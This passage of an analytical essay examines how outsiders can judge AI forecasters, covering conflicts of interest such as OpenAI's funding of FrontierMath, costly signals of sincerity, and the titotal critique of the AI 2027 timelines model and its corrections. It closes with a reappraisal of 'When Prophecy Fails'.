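Pay is the most visible tie between a forecaster and an AI company, but a critic of AI 2027 thinks it matters less than the information people see at work. OpenAI raises money by persuading investors that its technology will be worth a great deal, so it has reason to look for facts that support this claim and little reason to look for facts that don't. Someone who spends two years there will have seen much more evidence for the claim than against it. The critic accepts that nobody paid Kokotajlo to write the scenario, but says that wherever it depends on an open question, such as whether high benchmark scores lead to faster research, it assumes the answer OpenAI would prefer.

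A researcher who knew Kokotajlo replied that Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views before joining OpenAI, and that most of the scenario's main authors had never worked at a company trying to build AGI. The first point is a good one because it compares the same person's views before and after joining the company. Outsiders can often make this comparison by looking up what a forecaster wrote before taking a job. The critic's pattern also has a simpler explanation, which is that anyone who writes a scenario of very fast progress has to answer "yes" to most of these questions, wherever they used to work.

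The critic's argument is stronger when applied to the industry as a whole. Companies also influence people who have never worked for them, because they decide which results to publish. Former OpenAI staff have described a review process that holds bad news to a higher standard than good news. One of them told Transformer that the process also "shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", since few researchers want to spend months on a paper that the company may block. People outside the company don't know about the papers that researchers decide not to start.

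### The FrontierMath case

Companies sometimes pay for the tests that outsiders use to judge them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created a benchmark called FrontierMath from difficult mathematics problems. The problems were unpublished, which was supposed to stop AI companies from training on the answers. Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

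On the day of the announcement, Epoch released a new version of its paper on the benchmark, which thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. One of Epoch's contractors then complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had not been told about OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* repeats the post's claim that this applied to the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems, and reports that OpenAI had access to much, but not all, of the benchmark.

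Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI's contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that even then Epoch had not explained who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. It also disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned a harder set of problems.

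None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. It had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and later models have scored far higher, so AI really was getting better at mathematics. But a company that can read a test can prepare for it in many ways without training on the answers. Outsiders who heard about the 25% score probably assumed that OpenAI had never seen the questions, and they would have given the score less weight if they had known otherwise. Epoch deserves some credit for apologizing, but it would deserve more if it had explained everything before the complaint.

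Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks that disclosing interests helps outsiders less than people hope. Almost every expert has some interest to disclose, and the audience often knows about it already, as when a salesperson wants to make a sale. Disclosure would have helped a lot with FrontierMath, because people had assumed that the group that created the benchmark was independent of the company that got the record score.

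### Who pays for forecasts and safety research

Epoch AI gets most of its philanthropic money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Epoch's *Our Funding* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026, nearly half of the about $47.8 million Coefficient has granted Epoch since June 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports the AI Futures Project, gave Epoch $451,000 in the same month.

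Coefficient is just as important to the wider field. Transformer, which it also funds, counted more than $205 million in Coefficient grants since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on "navigating transformative AI". Government agencies have shown little interest in paying for AI alignment research, so someone who falls out with Coefficient has few other sources of funding.

Personal ties add to the dependence. METR, whose measurements many AI forecasts rely on, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle such conflicts in good faith. This is believable, but people acting in good faith can still have the honest kind of bias that Michaely and Womack described.

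A funder can influence forecasts without asking for a particular answer. If it thinks AI is dangerous, it will tend to support people whose work seems relevant to the danger, and the field will slowly fill with people who share its view. But Coefficient also has a reason to want accurate forecasts, since it uses them to decide what to fund. In this respect it is more like the industrial corporations in Laster's data than the independents. It also paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which barely changed the sceptics' minds. A funder that only wanted to spread alarm would probably not have paid for it.

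Someone could study this as Hong and Kubik studied analysts, by comparing researchers with equally accurate past forecasts and checking whether the more worried ones received more grants. Until someone does, claims about how much the funding distorts the field are mostly guesses.

### When the direction of the bias is unclear

An outsider can correct for a bias only if they know its direction. In finance the direction is sometimes obvious. Laster and colleagues describe a study in which the economist Takatoshi Ito found that exchange-rate forecasters leaned towards whatever would benefit their employers. An exporter gains from a weak currency and an importer from a strong one, so their forecasters' biases are easy to predict. But when Laster and colleagues looked at growth forecasts, they found that the type of employer predicted how far a forecast was from the consensus, but hardly ever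 whether it was above or below.

Some forecasts by AI companies serve the companies' financial interests. For example, a company that is raising money gains if people believe its next model will be very capable. It is harder to tell whether forecasts of danger also serve a company's interests.

| What an executive predicts | How it could help the company | How it could hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
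| AGI will arrive soon | Attracts investors and staff | Worries regulators, and disappoints investors if AGI is late |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Makes the product seem powerful, and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford | May lead to rules that slow the company down, and puts off customers |
| AI will be an ordinary technology | Reassures regulators and customers | Gives investors less reason to pay a high price for shares |

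Transformer uses the word "safety-washing" for company leaders who warn that AI could be catastrophic, then say that they must build it first because they are the responsible ones. This is an unusual way to sell a product. Tobacco companies, by contrast, denied that theirs was harmful. Safety-washing may well happen, but an observer could use self-interest to explain any row of the table.

When an executive warns that AI is dangerous and argues that the company should therefore build it quickly, the argument is convenient for the company. Support for a rule that would delay the company's own next model is harder to explain by self-interest, so it is better evidence of what the executive believes.

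Non-profit organisations have mixed incentives too. A group that works on AI risk has little reason to call the risk tiny, because donors would then spend their money elsewhere, or to call disaster almost certain, because donors don't like to fund hopeless causes. It can raise the most money by describing a serious danger that more funding would reduce. Grants therefore don't explain the most extreme pessimists well, but they could help explain why so many organisations describe the danger as large but manageable.

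### Do safety researchers gain from alarm?

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's work have argued about whether AI safety researchers exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. One said that anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find a thousand better careers. Another replied that safety researchers' job security and place in society depend entirely on the risk being high. A third said that people with these skills are in demand elsewhere, so they don't need the risk to be high to find work.

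This defence of the researchers is convincing about why people joined the field, especially in its early years, when it paid little and most academics thought it was eccentric, but less so about why they stay. Someone who has spent ten years on AI risk has friends, status and expertise that would lose much of their value if the risk turned out to be small, and a higher salary elsewhere would not replace them. Newcomers also sacrifice less. Training programmes in AI safety now turn away most applicants, and some safety researchers work for AI companies, which pay very well.

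Another reader objected that the accusation is too easy to make. The same reasoning could be used to accuse researchers of exaggerating nuclear war and climate change, and AI developers of playing down the dangers of AI because they want to look like inventors and not like a threat to humanity. The accusation could be true of all these people, so it can't settle who is right about AI. The same reader still thought that motivated reasoning might explain part of the gap between safety researchers and superforecasters.

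Skeptics of AI risk also have career interests. A professor known for saying the danger is imaginary would be embarrassed to change sides, and would probably lose readers and invitations. If career interests are a reason to discount a safety researcher's estimate, they are also a reason to discount the professor's.

### Costly acts

Forecasters can show their sincerity by doing something an insincere person would not do. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose his equity, which a defender later valued at millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the equity after journalists reported on it, so he may still own shares. Whether he does matters little for judging his honesty, because he did not know the outcome when he refused.

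The refusal is better evidence than a resignation would have been. People resign for many reasons, and some gain by it, so outsiders should weigh what the person lost against what they gained. A researcher who leaves an AI company with a warning may soon have a book contract or a well-funded organisation to run. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and said his age was one of his reasons for leaving, so he gave up less than a 30-year-old would have.

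The critic of AI 2027 also objects that people who leave a company loudly usually have a grievance against it, and that what they say next will probably be about that company. The scenario's leading company does closely resemble OpenAI. But a grievance would better explain an attack on OpenAI's management than a forecast that AI will soon be superhuman. A bitter former employee could hurt the company more by calling its technology overrated.

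In a workforce of thousands, a few people will resign in alarm even if most of the staff think the company is careful. People who leave because they find AI disappointing have less reason to announce it. The number of such resignations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even if everyone who resigns in alarm is honest.

Forecasters have an extra reason to be accurate when they stand to lose something only if they are wrong. Guerrero mentions that the China Southern Airlines officials in charge of protecting its computers from the Year 2000 bug were on a plane when the year 2000 began. This gave them a strong reason to check the systems properly and to tell the truth about them. Kokotajlo's refusal would have lost him the same amount of money whether or not his forecasts were right, so it gave him no extra reason to get the dates right.

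A public bet, like the airline officials' flight, gives forecasters a personal stake in being right, but a smaller one. At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, bet the sceptic Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000. On the money alone, Brundage should accept these odds only if he thinks he has more than a 91% chance of winning. But the publicity may be worth more to both of them than the stakes, and overconfident people are also happy to bet.

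Bets about human extinction hardly work, because nobody could collect the winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by 2030. If humanity survives, the bet amounts to a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation, and plenty of people who aren't worried about AI would borrow on those terms.

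### Why sincerity has a limited value

Guerrero treats an expert's sincerity and the quality of what the expert says as separate questions. A calculation with invented figures shows how much the first can contribute to the second. Suppose a sincere forecaster predicts AGI by 2030 with probability 0.6 if it is really coming by then and 0.3 if it isn't. An insincere forecaster makes the prediction with probability 0.9 either way, because it is good for business. If *s* is the chance that the forecaster is sincere, the likelihood ratio of the prediction is:

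ratio = [0.6*s* + 0.9(1 − *s*)] ÷ [0.3*s* + 0.9(1 − *s*)]

The last column below is for an outsider who starts with a 25% estimate.

| Chance that the forecaster is sincere | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 25% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 31% |
| 95% | 1.86 | 38% |
| 100% | 2 | 40% |

Suppose a forecaster's sacrifice raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that the forecaster is sincere from 60% to 95%. For that to happen, a sincere person would have to be about 13 times as likely as an insincere one to make the sacrifice. Yet the outsider's estimate that the prediction is true rises only from 31% to 38%. Even a completely sincere forecaster is only twice as likely to make the prediction when it is true as when it is false, so no sacrifice, however large, could make the prediction stronger evidence than that.

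Better judgement would raise this limit. If the probability that the forecaster made the prediction when it was false were 0.15 instead of 0.3, complete sincerity would give a ratio of 4, and the outsider's estimate would rise to 57%. Once an outsider is fairly sure that a forecaster is honest, evidence of skill is therefore more useful than more evidence of honesty.

Bias lowers the limit on how strong the evidence from a prediction can be, even when the forecaster is sincere. Suppose a sincere forecaster has spent years among people who expect AGI, and this has raised the probability that they predict it when it isn't coming from 0.3 to 0.45. If the probability that they predict it when it is coming remains 0.6, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.45, or 1.33, even if the outsider is certain that they are sincere. Their prediction is then about as strong as evidence as one from an unbiased forecaster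 who has a 40% chance of being insincere.

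## Responses to criticism as evidence of reliability

An outsider who trusts a forecaster's honesty still needs evidence of skill, and can get some from how the forecaster answers critics. A critic who knows the field can find faults that the outsider would miss, and the reply gives some idea of how much the forecaster knows and whether evidence can change their mind. Someone who expects AGI soon mainly because their friends do will probably keep expecting it even if a critic finds errors in their calculations.

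Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect argumentative justification. An argument justifies its conclusion directly when the listener has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Outsiders can seldom do this, because many premises are "esoteric", meaning that only an expert can tell whether they are true. An example is the claim that a benchmark score predicts how useful an AI will be in a research lab. Anyone patient enough can check whether a chart's caption matches the forecaster's own code, so that question is closer to what Goldman calls "exoteric".

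A listener who can't check an expert's rebuttals can still get indirect justification for believing her from how the debate goes. If she shows dialectical superiority and her opponent has no answer, a good explanation is that she knows more, and people who know more are right more often. The listener has to infer expertise from the performance and then truth from the expertise, and either inference can be wrong.

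Anderson's test in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* is easier to use. Her example of dialogic irrationality is a person who denies evolution and claims that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist responds by listing a series of fossils from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. If the denier simply repeats the claim, a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the palaeontologist got no answer. If the denier says that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply is false but still has the form of an answer. Listeners can use the test to spot people who ignore their critics, but not people who answer them badly.

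The philosopher Helen Longino applies a similar idea to whole communities. In her view, a community is objective to the extent that criticism can change what its members believe, and she proposes four norms for such a community. It should have recognised public venues for criticism. Its members should respond to criticism by gathering new data, revising arguments and sometimes changing their beliefs. Critics and defenders should share standards for judging who is right. Finally, people should have "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that a good objection from an unknown person gets a hearing while expertise still carries some weight.

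In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks objects that Longino's account seems to require scientists to cultivate racist and sexist colleagues for the sake of diverse criticism. Longino's defenders usually answer that such people break the uptake norm, which requires responding to criticism. Hicks thinks this answer misses what is wrong with Nazi scientists, which is that they are Nazis. The objection is moral, but forecasting has a similar problem, because a forecaster can answer critics well and still be badly wrong about AI.

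### The case against the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind AI 2027. The model estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's trend in time horizons, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes in early 2025 and grew until it reached the threshold the forecasters set for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland put that threshold at ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with him, put it at six weeks.

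Much depended on how the horizon would grow. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4, the one after that about 3.6. Even an endless series of such doublings takes a limited time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the time horizon is infinite. titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on how capable AI is today. The table shows the effect for Lifland's ten-year target, counted as 20,000 working hours. It leaves out any help that AI gives to AI research.

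| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

On the superexponential curve, moving an AI's starting point back by a factor of 60 billion, to 15 nanoseconds, delays its arrival by about eight months. When a Reddit user tried that starting point in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

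titotal thought that anyone who uses such a strange curve needs strong reasons for it, and that the forecasters had weak ones. They had argued, for instance, that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if the delay has shrunk, recent progress looks faster on a graph of release dates than it really was, which is a reason to expect less acceleration.

The model also fitted the past badly. It included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, set at about 1.1 for 2025. When titotal ran the model backwards to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. The superexponential curve also missed METR's older measurements. Even a good fit would have been weak evidence, because METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two different curves to them about equally well, and by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon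 while the other gave a few months.

Some of the charges were exoteric in Goldman's sense, meaning that a non-expert could check them. A graph that the AI 2027 team had publicised did not come from the model, and its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier when the model used 10%. The more elaborate version of the model supposedly began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but the code never used that curve and relied instead on the forecasters' own estimates of the date.

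### What the forecasters conceded and what they kept

Lifland first answered in a comment on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. They thanked titotal and awarded a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, and dropped the argument about release dates. But they still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that nobody had a better model. They wrote that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later added an edit saying that it plausibly would.

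They gave a much fuller answer in December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They traced the odd result for 2022 to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, but the code interpolated the multiplier itself. Halfway between 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 for a superhuman coder, this makes a large difference:

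as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The model had therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Fixing the bug made the median arrival date nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's older data much better, but Lifland and Kokotajlo volunteered that this was partly luck, since they had never tested the fit before publishing. That admission reflects better on them than the fix does, because they could easily have presented the new fit as a vindication.

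The forecasters defended their starting point. They argued that the doubling time depends on an AI's level of ability, so an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be on an earlier and slower part of the curve. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon, they said, should also lengthen the first doubling. This answers the objection, but the date of the infinite horizon still depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% by which each later one shortens, and nobody had measured the 10%. With 8%, which they have since adopted as their median, the same calculation gives 56 months instead of 45.

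The AI Futures Project admitted that its thinking about the superexponential curve had been underdeveloped, then concluded that it should have given the curve more weight than the original 45%. METR had already made the main argument for the curve. An AI that can do every task a human can, however long, has an infinite time horizon by definition. If such an AI ever arrives, the trend must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. This argument is valid, but it doesn't establish whether the faster growth starts next year or just before such an AI arrives.

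Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore added the argument that long tasks depend on planning and catching one's own mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should come more easily. titotal had already objected that AI learns from examples, and that there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones. Neither side has data that would decide this.

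Lifland tried to guess how much easier each doubling gets without looking at how the guess would affect the forecast. His answers were about 7% when comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and 30% when comparing weeks with years. These figures are still guesses, but making them blind prevents a forecaster from steering them towards a preferred date.

The AI Futures Project apologised for the graph and reported another bug that titotal had not found. The faulty curve had risen faster during 2025 than the model's typical path. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Kokotajlo had compared new AI results with that curve and treated them as mild support for the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that the mistake made their case look weaker than it was, because the same results would have been further ahead of the real model. An outsider would have to redo the comparison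 to check this.

### What changed in the model

The bug that titotal found accounts for only part of the eventual change in the forecast. Peter Johnson, another critic, also received $500. The two critics' corrections and a few of the forecasters' own fixes moved the median for a superhuman coder under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

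At the end of December the team replaced the model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the old model, with Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, gave January 2027, while the new model gave December 2031 with his median settings.

| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding fully | 2 years |
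| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

titotal's bug belongs in the first row. Much of the rest of that row comes from an assumption the forecasters had made without noticing, that improving AI software does not get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. They write that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. New evidence has since brought their dates forward again, so the size of the correction doesn't show that the later dates were right.

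The largest corrections all moved the forecast later. That could be chance, but people are less likely to look for a bug when the output looks right to them, and Kokotajlo had set the scenario in 2027 before the model was finished. A commitment can affect a forecast in this way without anyone deliberately altering a number. Other errors in the field have made forecasts too late. The AI Futures Project mentions that correcting some key inputs to an older model by Tom Davidson moves its forecast from about 2040 to about 2030. Lifland also seems to have expected the model's dates to be too early, since his overall median at publication was 2030, later than either version of the model gave, largely because he thought the factors they had left out would cause delays.

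### Arguments about tone and reviewers

titotal's title called the timeline models "bad", and LessWrong users spent a surprising amount of effort on that word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the critique as "high-effort, highly detailed, real engagement", but he disliked the title, which he thought lowered the forecast's status instead of making a specific claim. One reader replied that AI 2027 had used a gripping story and a media campaign to raise the status of its own views, so it was unfair to hold only the critic to a higher standard. Someone who had worked on the scenario answered that it had first gone through dozens of drafts and a great deal of technical discussion.

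The critic's use of the word "bad" makes the reply slightly more informative, because a hostile critic is harder to answer in detail than a friendly one. The word has no bearing on whether the curve is right.

The argument about reviewers matters more. The AI 2027 team had said that hundreds of people reviewed the text, which sounds like the kind of scrutiny Anderson wants, but a team member later explained that almost none of the people who were sent later drafts of the scenario seemed to have looked at the timelines write-up they also received. The model got about 5% as much work as the scenario. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did examine it, but mainly to supply their own numbers for its inputs, and no reviewer raised titotal's points.

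The number of reviewers was therefore almost worthless as evidence about the model, even if the reviewers improved the story. titotal's critique had no formal peer review either, although Lifland checked a draft for factual errors.

It was also unclear how much the model had mattered. The person who had worked on the scenario described the model as a sanity check that had little to do with why anyone believed in 2027. Kokotajlo thought this was partly right but understated the importance of the research. He had picked 2027 because of general arguments and a crude early version of the model, and the later modelling moved his median to 2028. He said the team would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

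If the forecast never depended on the model, titotal's critique of the model weakened the forecast less than readers thought, but readers also should not have found the model so impressive.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's deeper complaint was that people were making life decisions on the strength of a shoddy model attached to a short story. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with data before anyone acts on it. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

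The AI Futures Project answers that people can't avoid making assumptions about when AGI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades, has to make one, and ignoring AGI amounts to assuming it is far away. Lifland thinks "extreme uncertainty" doesn't help much until somebody puts numbers on it. It could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years or taking seriously the AI company staff who expect AGI very soon, and these lead to quite different plans.

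Another LessWrong writer looked for the life decisions titotal had in mind and found people moving into AI safety, saving more, and postponing doctorates, house purchases and children. The writer considered these reasonable hedges that do no permanent damage. This understates the risk of postponing children, since some people who wait will no longer be able to have them.

One commenter was unimpressed by the claim that the model was the least bad one available. The commenter thought that if small changes to the inputs change the result a lot, and the forecasters choose inputs that feel right, they might as well draw the curve by hand.

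The model seems to have been useful to the people who built it and to their critics. Because the forecasters had published their code, titotal could find a nine-month mistake, which would have been impossible if they had only offered a hunch. The model was more dangerous for readers who took it for a measurement. In the discussion after the critique, Lifland hesitated to add a prominent warning about how much guesswork it contained, because people outside the rationalist community might conclude that it was useless, though he said this might be motivated reasoning. The team later added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

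### Which responses are hardest to fake

Each likelihood ratio in the table compares a reliable forecaster with an unreliable one. "Reliable" means reasoning well and basing the answer on the evidence. The figures below are invented. They assume that a critic has found a serious error and that the outsider starts with even odds that the forecaster is reliable.

| Response | Reliable forecaster | Unreliable forecaster | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
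|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the critic politely | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Concedes details that don't affect the forecast | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Changes the method | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Changes the headline number | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| Repeats the claim without answering | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 17% |

Changing a method in response to criticism is stronger evidence of reliability than politeness or small concessions. Anyone can be polite, and forecasters can concede small points to seem fair while defending a large one. Changing the method takes work, and the new method may give an unwelcome answer. But forecasters can often get the old answer from a new model if it has many adjustable inputs, so an outsider should check whether the main forecast changed suspiciously little.

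The headline number is usually the most painful part of a forecast to change, because other people have repeated it and made plans around it. In this case, it was also in the project's name.

The bottom row shows Anderson's test. Failing it is strong evidence that a forecaster is unreliable, but passing it is only weak evidence of reliability. On these figures, 95% of reliable forecasters and 75% of unreliable ones pass, so a reliable forecaster is only about 1.3 times as likely to pass.

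An outsider shouldn't multiply the ratios together. Someone who changes the headline number has nearly always conceded some details too, so the smaller concessions add almost no evidence beyond the larger one. Multiplying the top four rows would give a ratio of 19, which is far too high.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were polite, conceded details within days, rebuilt their method and changed their forecast. By the table's figures, their response should get a ratio between 2.5 and 4. But their errors are also evidence, since the original program was only about 300 lines long and had a bug that shifted the forecast by nine months. If mistakes like that are twice as common among unreliable forecasters, they have a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying that by 3 for the response gives 1.5, which raises the outsider's estimate from 50% to only 60%.

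Counting errors unfairly favors forecasters who publish no code, though. A forecaster who just names a year in an interview never has to admit to a bug, because critics have no code to inspect. Publishing code is a good sign in itself, and it should offset part of the penalty for the errors critics find.

The conclusion that the forecasters kept is harder to judge. They called superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility when their model put the probability at about 55%, and still did when the corrected version put it at 30%. Both descriptions are reasonable, since most people would take a 30% chance of something so important seriously. But "serious possibility" is so vague that the forecasters could have kept using it after almost any correction. Keeping it would be better evidence of their reliability if they had said beforehand below what probability they would stop using it.

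### How the signal can mislead

Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can come from mastery of the subject, but also from skilled debating or good witness coaching. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks a confident manner is least trustworthy where people will pay a lot for it, as they do in court. Public debate about AI also rewards a confident manner, with podcast invitations and book sales. A written exchange with published code is therefore better evidence than a stage debate, because readers can soon find a wrong formula, however fluently its author defends it.

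Dialectical superiority also depends on how much work each side has done, as in the comparison with Christian apologetics that Sempere quotes.

The critic may be wrong, too. A forecaster who drops a good number because of a bad objection is showing weakness. Suppose that when the criticism is mistaken, 5% of reliable forecasters change their headline number and 15% of unreliable ones do. An outsider who gives the criticism a 50% chance of being sound has to average these figures with those in the table:

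(0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%) ÷ (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 15%) = 22.5 ÷ 12.5 = 1.8

The ratio drops from 4 to 1.8 because the outsider can't tell a good correction from a needless concession. To judge the reply, they have to judge the criticism, which they lack the expertise to do. They can avoid this problem only when both sides agree that something was wrong. Nobody disputes that the multiplier had a bug, so an outsider can accept that without following the mathematics.

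Silence is difficult to interpret. AI 2027 attracted almost a million visitors within weeks, and its authors could not have answered everyone who disagreed with them. For this reason, Anderson applies her test only where an exchange has clearly taken place. Reliable and unreliable forecasters both ignore weak critics, so ignoring them has a ratio near 1. Silence is more informative when well-informed people on both sides keep asking for an answer to a particular critique. Forecasters can also appear responsive by answering many critics, all of them weak. An outsider should look for the objection that the forecaster's own allies find most troubling, and check whether and how the forecaster responded to it.

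A community can also welcome criticism of details while ignoring criticism of its premises. The AI Futures Project offered money for finding errors, which encourages people to search the code. A bounty can't easily reward someone for arguing that nobody can forecast AGI by extending a trend. The team did accept some criticism of the model's structure, and the replacement model differs in more than its inputs. But the team kept the idea that extending METR's trend is the best available method.

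The exchange met most of Longino's norms fairly well. It took place in public, it led to changes in the model, and an anonymous physicist with no standing in AI research got a detailed answer. But it failed her norm of shared standards. titotal judges a model by whether it is good enough to act on, and by that standard fixing a bug in this one makes little difference. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge it against the alternatives, so they can always reply that titotal has not offered a better one. Each side can therefore answer every point the other makes and still seem evasive to it, and onlookers will tend to side with whoever uses the standard they already held.

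### titotal's replies to critics

The same tests apply to titotal, whose critique became one of the best-known sceptical responses to AI 2027. titotal accused the forecasters of leaving an important input out of their write-up. When they pointed out that it was there, titotal apologised for alleging a falsehood but maintained that the write-up was misleading. The forecasters have since clarified that passage, so the second charge was probably fair. titotal also wrote that an AI able to do tasks that take a human a thousand years would be superintelligent. Readers objected that some existing software already contains a thousand years of human work, and titotal changed the claim to "extremely powerful".

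These are honest corrections, but they belong in the second row of the table. titotal could hardly have reached the fourth row, because titotal gave no headline number to change. The AI Futures Project had invited other people to write their own scenarios, and titotal contributed "Slopworld", but said it was not a forecast. A critic can find a bug without making a forecast, and titotal's refusal to guess may well be wise. But it gives outsiders less evidence for judging titotal's reliability about the future of AI than they have for judging Lifland's. They can see that titotal is good at checking models, but that is a different skill from forecasting.

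titotal's reaction to the new model was weaker than the original critique. When a reader asked for an opinion, titotal was not keen to go through it all again. After a quick look, titotal had seen no attempt to test the model against real data, and thought that METR's plain exponential had held up better than the superexponential curve. The complaint about data resembles one that the forecasters had answered at length only weeks earlier, though about the old model. This isn't dialogic irrationality, because titotal was open about having only glanced at the update and did not claim to have refuted it. But it would be a mistake to give the remark the same weight as the earlier work.

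titotal wrote the critique in spare time, while the AI Futures Project employs people to make forecasts. Declining to review a second model is what a busy volunteer would do whether or not the model was any good, so it is almost no evidence about the model or about titotal. If the forecasters had ignored a critique that people on their own side were praising, that would have counted against them much more.

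## How forecasters revise after a failed prediction

Forecasters can rebut a critic more easily than they can explain away a predicted date that has passed. Many people believe that committed groups explain it away anyway, and that those who have given up a lot for a prophecy believe it more firmly after it fails. If that were generally true, strongly committed AI forecasters would learn nothing from their failed predictions.

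### The flood that did not come

The belief that a failed prediction can strengthen believers' commitment comes mainly from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages. Martin predicted that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. When no saucers came, she announced a new message saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The psychologists reported that the members, who had shown little interest in recruiting, now contacted newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger made the case a founding example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their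 beliefs conflict with each other or with events, which they may reduce by explaining the conflict away.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that most of this account is false. The group had been recruiting for months before the prediction failed, and it dissolved soon afterward. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's most important followers, had sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers, and he lost his university job for promoting her teachings. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the 24 books of her later teachings neither defend nor describe the prediction.

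The observers also helped produce the reaction they reported. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prediction failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed and told him, "I've given up just about everything," and said he could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the flood only after that. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

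The psychologists had a theory to protect, and they interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. The book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, after a predicted visit by aliens had failed to happen, Martin spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant, and the book presents this as evidence of new zeal.

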